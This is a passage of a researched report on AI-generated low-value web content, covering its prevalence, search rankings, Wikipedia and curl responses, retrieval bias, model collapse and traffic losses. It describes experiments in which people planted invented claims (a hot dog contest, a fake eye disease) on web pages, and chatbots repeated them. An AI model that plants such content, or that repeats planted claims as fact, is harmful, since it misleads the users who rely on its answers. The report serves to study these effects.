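Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 used AI in 1.7% of articles, and smaller ones in 9.3%. The rate was 31% for articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish. Chatbots are already weak on local facts and on questions in other languages. If AI also writes the few local reports that exist, readers have less independent reporting to check an answer against.

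Readers could seldom tell. Russell and colleagues read 200 of the flagged articles and found only seven that disclosed the use of AI.

### Is AI text less accurate?

Russell and colleagues also found made-up claims in 41% of the articles labelled as AI-generated. This was 8.2 times the rate in human-written articles, which implies a rate of about 5% in the latter.

Dolezal and colleagues estimated the rate of false statements in each month's sample from the wider web. Months with more AI text did not have significantly higher rates. But three-quarters of the US adults they surveyed believed they were encountering more false information as AI content spread.

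These findings can both be true. Russell and colleagues compared individual articles, while Dolezal and colleagues compared 33 monthly averages. Those averages could easily hide an effect, especially if AI replaced carelessly written human pages. The newspaper result is better evidence that unchecked AI text contains more errors, but it concerns news, where a model cannot rely on facts that thousands of older pages repeat.

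Dolezal and colleagues found that the content of AI-written sites was, by their measure, 33% more alike than that of other sites. Someone who opens three AI-written guides to the same repair may therefore see the same advice three times and mistake it for confirmation.

### Advertising and search results

Advertising records are one sign that people open slop. A page sends an advertising request when it loads and has a space to fill. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, an Axios article by Flynn and Fischer (2026), reports that AI slop pages sent 184 million of these requests in January 2026 and 834 million in September, according to DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising. DoubleVerify also found that traffic to slop sites was four times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and that there were more than five times as many of them.

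The figures are good evidence of growth, but they count advertising requests, so they do not show what share of people's reading is slop. One visit can produce several requests, and automated visitors can produce them too. Requests also rise when a site adds more adverts to each page or when DoubleVerify identifies more sites as slop.

Search results give a better idea of what someone with a routine query might see. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 wikiHow articles and looked at the top 20 results for each. For 43.8% of the searches, at least one of the first ten results led to a mostly machine-written site.

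The researchers identified 2,470 mostly machine-written sites, which appeared an average of 6.1 times each. They therefore account for about 15,000 of up to 200,000 results, or roughly 7.5%, not 43.8%. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could classify fewer than a third of the sites. Among results from the classified sites, about one in seven led to a mostly machine-written site.

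These sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 against 11. Bing therefore did little to push them down, although it had no reason to if their advice was sound. The study by He and Govindan measured who wrote the pages but did not test whether the instructions worked.

Some of the sites clearly received little human attention. One published car maintenance guides that each began with stray formatting code from a chatbot. The largest group with a common owner in the researchers' web samples had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and attributed every post to one invented author. Mostly machine-written sites were less likely than others to ask for subscriptions or donations (3.1% compared with 8.6%), which suggests their owners depend on one-time visitors.

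AI search tools use machine-written pages too, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that most of the ones they cited were scattered among little-known sites.

### Has search become worse?

Search engines had trouble with low-value pages before AI text was common. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to have more affiliate links, which pay the publisher when a reader buys something, and showed signs of poorer writing. Changes to the search engines temporarily reduced the spam.

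Newer research does not settle whether AI has made search results worse. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) compared three search engines and found that Bing gave the best coding advice, judging by how high it ranked Stack Overflow. It did not compare results from different years, and the researchers pointed out that reliable long-term measures of search quality are lacking.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) tracked Google's search results over time. Google completed three general updates and two spam updates during the study, and they had no large effect on the average quality of the sites in its results, though the average could hide changes for particular kinds of search. Google had also shown warnings above poor results for some searches. It seems to have stopped, even though many of those searches still produced poor results.

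The rise in AI text alone is therefore weak evidence that search results have gotten worse. To measure a decline, researchers would need to repeat the same searches over several years and check whether the advice in the results was right.

### Spam rules and labels

Google's spam policy covers AI text only indirectly. According to *SlopShape*, it forbids publishing pages in bulk mainly to raise their search rankings rather than to help readers, whether people or software wrote them. A technician can therefore still use AI to improve a tested guide. But to enforce the policy, Google has to judge a publisher's purpose, which is harder than counting pages.

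Labels on AI content would let readers decide for themselves, but they depend on publishers' honesty or on detectors. The newspapers' record on disclosure suggests that few publishers volunteer the information. Detectors work better for estimating totals than for judging individual writers, because researchers can correct a total for false alarms, while a false alarm about one writer can damage that person's reputation. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its 2026 winner under review in October, after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of the story. The author denies using AI. Dolezal and colleagues suggest verifying that a person wrote a text instead of trying to detect AI afterwards.

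### Wikipedia's rules

Princeton University researchers estimated that about 5% of some 3,000 new English-language Wikipedia articles from August 2024 were AI-generated. English Wikipedia went further than most sites in dealing with such content in August 2025, when its volunteers adopted a rule that lets editors nominate suspected AI articles for speedy deletion, without the usual week of discussion. Typical grounds are invented references and leftover phrases meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on".

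That rule catches careless copying but not a writer who deletes the telltale phrase. In March 2026 the volunteers then banned using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Editors may still use AI to correct their own writing and to translate articles from other editions of Wikipedia.

Software now helps enforce the rules. Since December 2025, a filter has checked edits for possible AI text, and since September 2026, another has checked for references that may come from a chatbot. The editing software also warns people when they paste text containing hidden data from a chatbot.

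It is hard to tell how well this works. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded a volunteer project to remove AI text, called speedy deletion a "band-aid". Nobody appears to have repeated the Princeton count since the ban, and a new count would be even harder if contributors had become better at hiding their use of AI. The rules do at least spare editors a week of argument over each of the worst articles.

### The curl project's bug reports

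People who review submissions have to read slop whether or not it reaches the public. The best-documented example is curl, free software for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws. The scheme uncovered 87 confirmed flaws and cost more than $100,000.

The share of reports that described a real security flaw fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, as the number of AI-written reports surged. Reviewers went from reading six or seven reports for every real flaw to reading more than 20. Many of the false reports were long and plausible, so disproving them took hours.

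According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, curl founder and lead developer Daniel Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project then stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

Money alone cannot explain the slop, because similar projects that also paid for reports, including Ruby and Node, did not see a comparable rise. Some AI-assisted reports were also valid. In the 13 December 2025 issue of his newsletter *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that two of that week's six reports were clearly slop, but that AI tools had found all three real flaws then waiting for publication.

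Within months, the slop had almost disappeared. Stenberg's April post, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), has a section headed "No more AI slop". Nearly every report still showed signs of AI, but about 15–16% described confirmed flaws, according to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs worth fixing. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending payments may also have discouraged some bad reports, but it cannot explain why AI became so much better at finding real flaws.

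The reviewers' workload kept growing. Stenberg described a "plain security report tsunami" that took up hours of his day (Willison, 2026). By the middle of the year, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice as many as in 2025. The team refused all security reports in July so it could rest, which Stenberg (2026) called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The October release fixed 22 security flaws, including a serious one that Anthropic's scanning software helped find. Later that month, curl began asking people to report less serious flaws in public so outsiders could help assess them.

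## Does low-value content make AI answers and later models worse?

AI systems draw on the same web that people read, so a poor page can mislead someone who never opens it. An AI search tool may fetch the page and repeat what it says, sometimes within hours of publication. That harm can end when the page disappears or the search company ranks it lower. A developer may also include the page in the training text for a later model. One page among billions seldom affects the model, but large numbers of similar pages might, and developers cannot easily remove that effect afterwards.

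### The hot dog champion

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website, which gets few visitors. He ranked himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims within 24 hours. He also invented several traffic police officers who were famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer looked them up during the interview, Google's AI Overview described two of them as real people.

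Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival article that ranked her first, but the AI she asked still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. He says AI is reliable on subjects such as Plato's ideas, where a vast number of pages agree, but weak on product recommendations and local businesses. A question about an obscure appliance is more like the hot dog contest, because a single page may supply the whole answer.

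In an earlier case, in early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and in two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that other scientists have not yet reviewed. At least one paper stated that it was entirely made up. By April, Copilot described bixonimania as a rare condition and Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some of the answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that did not mention the disease. Several scientists also cited the papers, apparently without reading them. The server has since removed both papers.

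Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how training data shapes a chatbot's answers, but the short delay suggests that at least some of the chatbots found the posts by searching the web.

Germain and Osmanovic Thunström deliberately planted false information, while most producers of slop don't care whether a page is true. An AI search tool has no direct way to distinguish deliberate falsehoods from careless errors, so a carelessly written guide with the wrong button sequence can also reach people through AI answers.

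Google has since reworded its spam policy to cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", and may lower the ranking of sites that break the policy or remove them from results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the new wording to 15 May and notes that it adds no new rules. According to Ticong's *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026), Google told reporters that it was already enforcing the rules. If so, that enforcement missed Germain's article, and new wording alone will not make similar articles easier to catch. The policy also does not apply to ChatGPT.

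### Generative engine optimisation

Germain was parodying a real business called generative engine optimisation, which means writing or arranging web content so that AI systems will cite or repeat it. Some of this helps readers too. For example, a manufacturer that puts the exact model name and the descaling steps in plain text on one page makes them easier for both chatbots and owners to find. But the practice also includes a company publishing a list of the best accounting software with its own product first. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT cited a self-promoting list of this kind in roughly 44% of searches for the best product in a category.

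*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) put the same questions to AI search tools every day for 90 days and recorded which pages the tools retrieved and which they cited. Most of the variation in citations arose during retrieval, before the tools wrote anything. A publisher's main task is therefore to get its pages retrieved.

The researchers also found that ordinary search rankings were a poor guide to what the AI tools retrieved. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the sites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. A page that few people would scroll down to can therefore still supply the AI answer, so a good ranking system does not fully protect that answer from low-quality content. The cited sites were still more credible on average than the first page of results as a whole.

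### How often AI answers cite AI-written pages

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos asked four AI search tools 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the text of 19,154 pages the tools cited through Pangram's detector, which classified about 16% of them as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

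These figures are probably too low. The researchers tested the detector on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI slop, and it missed 31.4% of them. If it missed the same share of AI-written pages among the citations, the true overall figure would be about 23% (16 ÷ 0.686).

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) reports a much higher figure for ChatGPT. A different detector, GPTZero, flagged 38.9% of ChatGPT's references as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. These figures also include pages that mixed human and AI writing. Druck and Smith, who work for the marketing firm Graphite, mostly used questions that asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in a city. Marketers compete hardest for those questions, and 45.8% of the references for them were flagged in June, compared with 27.5% for questions seeking general advice.

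Using an even broader definition, Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* puts the share of cited pages with at least some AI assistance at 87.8%.

So much of the web now contains AI text that AI systems could cite a lot of it without preferring it. Ahrefs found practically no correlation (0.017) between the amount of AI text on a page and its place in the order of citations. But Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, found that in searches on subjects such as health and money, AI Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones with the same search ranking. The two findings are compatible because Ahrefs studied the order of pages Google had already chosen to cite, while Kakimov and colleagues studied which pages it chose.

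One well-known AI-written source is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia from Elon Musk's AI company. It opened in October 2025, and answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews soon began to cite it. Grokipedia was still a minor source overall, according to beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*.

### Do retrieval systems favour AI text?

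Many AI search tools find pages with a neural retriever. This model turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's. Researchers can test a retriever for bias by giving it two versions of each passage, one written by a person and the other reworded by a language model without changing the meaning.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 retrievers and 14 collections of text. Five of the retrievers had been trained mainly on examples that people had labelled as relevant to a query. Each of these favoured the AI version in all 14 collections, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The other eight had mixed preferences.

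Training on labelled examples seems to cause the bias toward AI-written text. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared two versions of the retriever Contriever on 300 scientific queries. Without training on labelled examples, Contriever ranked the correct human-written passage first for 27.7% of the queries and the correct AI-written one first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, a widely used set of labelled examples, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

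Huang and colleagues suggest that the passages people label as relevant tend to read more smoothly than the rest. A retriever can then learn to favor smooth writing, which AI produces in large amounts. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the link they measured between smoothness and a passage's score was very weak, and Xion and Nejdl found that a similar measure predicted relevance hardly better than chance. But developers can reduce a bias that comes from training. Huang and colleagues did so by choosing training examples in which smoothness was a less useful clue, and also by removing part of the retriever's numerical representation.

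These were research models, while commercial search engines also use other signals, such as links between sites. On Bing, the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan identified ranked slightly lower than the rest. The two versions of each passage also said the same thing, so choosing the AI version would not have made an answer wrong. The bias would do more damage if it ranked a fluent guide with a missing step above a clumsy guide that works, but neither team tested this.

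### Accuracy as AI pages spread

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested accuracy directly. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages for each from Google. They then added AI-written pages one at a time until each question had 20 of them, two-thirds of its total. A small model, GPT-5-nano, answered from the ten pages that a ranking system put first.

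In one version of the experiment, the added pages imitated the work of a competent content farm, each combining material from several original pages. In the other version, a model wrote the pages without seeing the originals and then replaced correct names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. The researchers also compared ranking by BM25, an older method based on matching words, with ranking by a language model.

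| Pages added | Ranking system | AI share of the ten pages ranked first | Accuracy with no AI pages | Accuracy with 20 AI pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | BM25 | 81% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| Competent | Language model | 80% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Misleading | BM25 | 19% | 68.2% | 65.6% |
| Misleading | Language model | 0.1% | 68.4% | 67.9% |

The competent pages took over the results without making the answers noticeably worse. These pages were correct more often than the original pages (66.8% compared with 51.7%), presumably because each drew on several sources. The misleading pages did little harm because they rarely ranked well, and the model almost never cited them even when they ranked well.

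This is reassuring about slop that copies good pages while those pages still exist. But the ten original pages stayed available throughout, so the system could always find something better. Germain's article did not have to compete with better pages. The experiment also could not show what happens if the people who wrote the originals stop writing.

Druck and Smith studied variety instead of accuracy. In one of their simulations, a model answered a question ten times from real web pages, then turned one of its answers into an article. That article replaced one of the pages, and the process repeated. When they asked GPT-5.2 for the best streamers on Twitch, a video site, the ten answers named different people at first but all named the same ones after five rounds. Ninja, who had appeared often, no longer appeared, and xQc had gone from half the answers to all of them.

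Of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended with ten essentially identical answers. In one set of simulations, a single AI-written article raised the share of comparison questions with identical lists from about 3% to 22.8%. The models cited their own articles disproportionately often, even after Druck and Smith allowed for quality. Chance partly determined which names remained, since repeated runs of the same question ended with different lists.

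No new human-written pages appeared during the simulations, so the process was probably faster than it would be on the real web. Druck and Smith also left out questions with one correct answer, for which the reader wants ten identical answers. For routine queries, the risk is mainly to tasks with several good methods. If AI answers settle on one method for removing candle wax from a tablecloth, people may stop hearing about a method that suits their fabric better.

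### How model collapse works

A poor page can also affect a model's training. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026) explains that they distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

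Druck and Smith illustrate the cause with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, there is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up. If that happens and they reweight the die to match those ten rolls, it will never land on 2 again, however many times they repeat the process. Rare facts are at risk for the same reason. If one page in 1,000 mentions a fact, a random sample of 1,000 pages will miss it 37% of the time, while a fact on one page in 20 will almost certainly be in the sample.

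The loss can also be gradual. Suppose a researcher takes 100 samples from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. The researcher then draws 100 new samples from the fitted curve, throws the old ones away and repeats. The fitted variance measures the spread of the samples around their own mean, which is usually a little closer to them than the true mean is. On average, it is therefore slightly too small:

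expected fitted variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × previous variance

With *n* = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round. After 100 rounds, it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37% of the original. Values at least three standard deviations from the mean originally turned up about once in 370 draws. With 37% of the variance and the same mean, they would turn up about once in 1.4 million.

A few unusually high runs raise the average to 37%, but a typical run keeps only about 13% of the variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance would stop the average from shrinking, but a typical run would still keep only about 36%. So random sampling would reduce variety even without the formula's bias.

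### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can keep their old data. If they add each new batch to all of it, the error stays below a fixed limit however many rounds follow.

The bell curve shows why. If the researcher keeps every sample and fits each new curve to the whole collection, the first fit still loses 1% of the variance on average. The second loses a quarter of 1%, the third a ninth of 1%, and so on, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. The losses add up to about

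1% × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 1% × π²/6 ≈ 1.6%

The number of samples matters too:

| Samples in each round | Expected variance left after 100 rounds if old samples are discarded | Expected variance left if old samples are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.98% |

Real training is closer to the last column, because developers still have copies of the web from before ChatGPT. But a language model is far more complicated than a bell curve, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved their limit for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data.

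Later work has mostly confirmed that some real data makes a large difference. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple model when model-generated (synthetic) data completely replaces real data. It also argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on keeping a high enough proportion of real data.

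*Context Collapse* cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but a model can stop improving without getting worse. Suppose someone estimates an average from a huge number of measurements, and one in 1,000 comes from a faulty instrument that reads 10 units too high. More measurements will reduce the random error, but the estimate will stay 0.01 units too high. Whether such a limit matters depends on how wrong the synthetic data is and how much accuracy the user needs.

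### Checking synthetic data

Developers also generate synthetic data on purpose, and they can check it before using it. A program can run code or verify a mathematical proof and discard the failures. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked selection of synthetic data was much better for training than unchecked data, and in some cases better than the full set of human-written data.

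Checking synthetic data helps only if the checker is good. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that, in linear regression, the benefit depends on how much synthetic data there is, how strict the checker is and whether it is biased. A checker that makes the same mistakes as the model will let them through.

This helps more with mathematics and programming than with household questions. No program can confirm that a guide to replacing a washing machine's door seal works, because someone has to try it on the machine. A developer can compare the guide with other web pages, but if those pages are copies of one another, their agreement is weak evidence that the guide is correct.

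### Why models have kept improving

Leading models have become more accurate since 2024, even as AI came to write or edit about a third of new English-language web pages. This is strong evidence against the rapid decline seen when each generation of models is trained only on the previous generation's output. Developers keep older text, filter what they collect and add data they have checked, so the conditions for severe collapse have not arisen.

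It is weaker evidence that AI text does no harm. Better training methods and more computing power could have outweighed a modest harm. A developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with recent AI text and one without it, to measure that harm. This is very expensive for a leading model.

Average scores could also hide the loss of rare facts, which is the first stage of collapse. A model might improve at mathematics, programming and French history but lose the ability to explain how to thread a sewing machine discontinued in 1974, and few tests would include that question. A chatbot with web search could still answer it if the search finds the right page, but one that answers without searching might produce a fluent guess.

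Languages with little text online are at greater risk. A few thousand AI-written or machine-translated pages could outnumber the human-written ones in a small language, but would be a tiny fraction of the English web. Filters are also less reliable outside English. The free detector that Visokay and colleagues used missed most of the non-English AI text. And a small language has fewer people who might notice a mistake and publish a correction, so an error in the training text is more likely to stay there.

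## Do the sites behind AI answers keep their readers and contributors?

Developers can filter out bad text and keep copies of the old web, but they still need someone to write a guide to a washing machine that went on sale last month. Most people who write such pages get something from each visit, and they lose it when an AI answer replaces the visit. A repair site earns advertising money, a software company hopes readers of its free documentation will buy something, and a Wikipedia volunteer likes to know that people read the article.

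There is now good evidence that AI answers reduce visits to the sites behind them. It is much less clear to what extent the drop in visits leads to fewer or worse pages.

### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

In a zero-click search, the user opens none of the results. Some users stop because they have their answer and others because they have given up, so a count of zero-click searches alone does not show whether an AI answer replaced a visit. To find out, researchers need to see what similar users do when no AI answer appears.

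In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a browser extension to vary what people saw when they searched Google. They paid 1,065 US adults who used Google in desktop Chrome to keep the extension installed for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search.

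The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview, which was on about 41% of searches. On those searches, the two main groups behaved very differently:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, not counting adverts | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |

AI Overviews cut organic clicks by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%. These figures come from the study's June 2026 revision, as described by PPC Land. The first version, from April, gave 38% and 33%, and both sets of figures still circulate. The revision used slightly fewer searches (68,089 instead of 70,132), but the conclusion is the same.

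Several checks support the result. The groups clicked about equally often when Google had no overview to show. More than 95% of people in both groups had noticed no change or were unsure. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*, the researchers later switched the groups, and clicks fell among people who got their overviews back and rose among those who lost them.

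Almost all of the loss of clicks occurred when the overview was at the top of the page, and the first ordinary result lost the most. The loss was also concentrated in searches for information. People who wanted a particular website or planned to buy something clicked about as often with an overview as without one, although there were fewer of these searches and a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Routine queries are searches for information, so the pages that answer them are among the most likely to lose clicks.

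Most searches in the experiment had no overview, so the loss across all searches was smaller:

0.41 × (0.62 − 0.37) ≈ 0.10 clicks lost per search

People who saw Google as usual made 0.53 organic clicks per search overall. Without overviews they would have made about 0.63, so overviews reduced clicks by roughly 16%. This loss will grow if Google shows overviews on more searches.

The overviews did not measurably change the number of searches or the number of clicks on adverts on Google. People clicked an advert on only about one search in 50 when an overview appeared, so the experiment could have missed a small change in those clicks.

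### Did people gain anything?

People with and without overviews were equally satisfied with Google, rating it about 4 out of 5. They also gave almost identical ratings for the quality of information and the ease of finding it. Radsch (2026) concludes in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, a commentary on the experiment, that users gain nothing measurable from overviews.

That is a fair description of the ratings, but people in the survey gave a general impression after two weeks. The survey did not measure whether they found the right answer or how long they took. Someone who saved 20 seconds looking up the boiling point of ethanol is unlikely to remember it when rating a search engine. The ratings show that people noticed no difference from the overviews, but they don't show that the overviews are useless.

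People sent to AI Mode made only 0.36 organic clicks per search and rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. Many dropped out or installed software to get ordinary search results back, and those who stayed had to use a conversational tool even to find their bank's website. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of how satisfied people are when they choose AI Mode for a question that suits it.

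Visits were of similar quality in the groups with and without AI Overviews. In both groups, about four in ten clicks led back to the results page, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds, and time on the site was much the same. These results don't fit Google's long-standing claim that the clicks it still sends are better ones. Liz Reid has said that AI Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", visits that people abandon almost at once. If so, visits in the group without overviews should have been noticeably worse on average, because the additional clicks made up about 40% of that group's clicks on the affected searches.

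Google rejected Pew's earlier finding that people click less when an overview appears, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The complaint about queries is harder to make against this study, because the participants typed their own searches. But they were all Americans on desktop computers, recruited through a site for paid studies, and the effect may be different on phones.

In December 2026, Google began to show site owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. It says that half of the sites that appear there daily have a higher click-through rate, meaning clicks per appearance, than they have in search as a whole. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, did not find a higher rate on most of the sites he checked, though he acknowledges that they are not a fair sample. He also points out that the new data cannot show how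 many visits AI has displaced. A site can have a high click-through rate in AI Overviews and still have lost readers who would have come from an ordinary link.

### Wikipedia's missing visitors

Wikipedia publishes its traffic data, so researchers can study it without relying on a company's own account. Google launched AI Overviews for all US users in May 2024, well before it launched them in Germany or France. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used the delay as a natural experiment. They compared visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same with French. A worldwide change in interest in a subject should affect both versions of an article, so the comparison cancels it out.

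Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French. The researchers estimated the loss at around 100 million visits a month.

The first version of the paper, published in February 2026, reported a much larger figure, about 15%. It counted all page views and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. The average English article fell from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a drop of 242. The average article in the other languages fell from about 153 to 133, a drop of roughly 21. The English drop was larger by 221 views, which is about 15% of the initial 1,458.

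The trouble is that an article with ten times as many readers will lose ten times as many views in the same seasonal dip. In percentage terms, English articles fell by 16.6% and the others by 13.5%:

1 − (0.834 ÷ 0.865) ≈ 3.6%

The revised paper compares percentage changes, and its estimate of about 5% is the better one to use, though it is not very secure. The language editions had already drifted apart a little before the launch. The result holds if later drift unrelated to AI was at most 40% as large as the biggest earlier change for German, or 35% for French. A comparison with Japanese over a shorter period gives a fall of 16.5%, but the researchers treat it only as support for the direction of the effect.

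A 5% fall in traffic is compatible with a 40% fall in clicks, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and most searches had no overview. Suppose half of the search visits came from Americans and 18% of their searches had one, a share that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan take from outside audits:

0.5 × 0.18 × 0.398 ≈ 3.6%

According to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure.

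The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has reported a larger fall in human visits, of about 8% over several months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024. *Wikipedia Reports Traffic Decline as A.I. Changes How Users Seek Information* explains that the decline emerged only after the foundation improved its detection of bots that passed for people. It attributes the decline to social media as well as AI, but a year-on-year comparison can't separate their effects.

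### Do fewer readers mean fewer writers?

The best evidence that volunteers write less when they lose their audience comes from a 2011 study by Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu of mainland China's 2005 block of Wikipedia. Contributors to the Chinese edition who lived elsewhere could still edit it, but many of their readers had gone, and their contributions fell by 42.8% on average. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite this study but did not measure editing themselves. The block also removed fellow editors and was far more drastic than a 5% fall in search traffic, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI Overviews.

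So far there is little sign that Wikipedia's editors are leaving or editing less overall. King's College London reports that its researchers found no fall in page views, visitors, edits or numbers of editors in 12 languages after ChatGPT's launch. Views grew more slowly, though, in languages whose speakers could use ChatGPT.

Stable totals can hide losses on particular subjects. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT wrote on the same subject with articles that did not. Among new and popular articles, the similar ones lost more views and more edits after ChatGPT's launch. This suggests that people used ChatGPT in place of Wikipedia, but not necessarily that Wikipedia was harmed, since the subjects ChatGPT already covered well are also those that least need another editor.

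### Questions that nobody posts

The strongest evidence that AI has reduced contributions comes from Stack Overflow. Activity there was already declining before ChatGPT, so some of the steep drop afterwards might have happened anyway. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites.

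Stack Overflow lost contributions more directly than a repair site would. The people who used to post questions there now ask a chatbot, which leaves fewer questions for others to answer. More visitors from Google would not necessarily bring the questions back.

Del Rio-Chanona and her colleagues found evidence that Stack Overflow has lost more than simple, repeated questions. Losing only those would matter little, since volunteers spent much of their time closing duplicates and a chatbot can explain how to sort a list. But in that case the remaining posts should have become better on average, and beginners should account for most of the fall. Instead, readers' votes on posts showed no significant change, and experienced users cut back about as much as inexperienced ones.

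A second study from 2024, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, further supports the reply. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found that the decline was concentrated among newer users and on topics that ChatGPT handled well. They found no decline in programming communities on Reddit, where people also come for conversation. The two studies divided users differently and covered only the first months after ChatGPT's release, and neither measured how many of the missing questions would have been duplicates.

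Many of the simple questions people now ask chatbots would probably have been repeats on Stack Overflow, but some would have been new. When a new version of a program breaks a familiar command, the first person to ask why may be a beginner. On Stack Overflow, the answer would have helped everyone who hit the same problem later, while in a private chat it helps only the person who asked. The chatbot's developer may learn from the conversation, but other developers and people who use search engines won't.

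### Publishers and software documentation

Most of the evidence on commercial sites comes from the companies themselves. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) collects several of their accounts. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%, a worst-case figure from a company seeking the regulator's help. A trade body found losses of 1–25% in Google traffic among 19 members in May and June 2025. Google's share of visits to The New York Times fell from 44% to 35.5% in three years, but that could be because visits from other sources grew.

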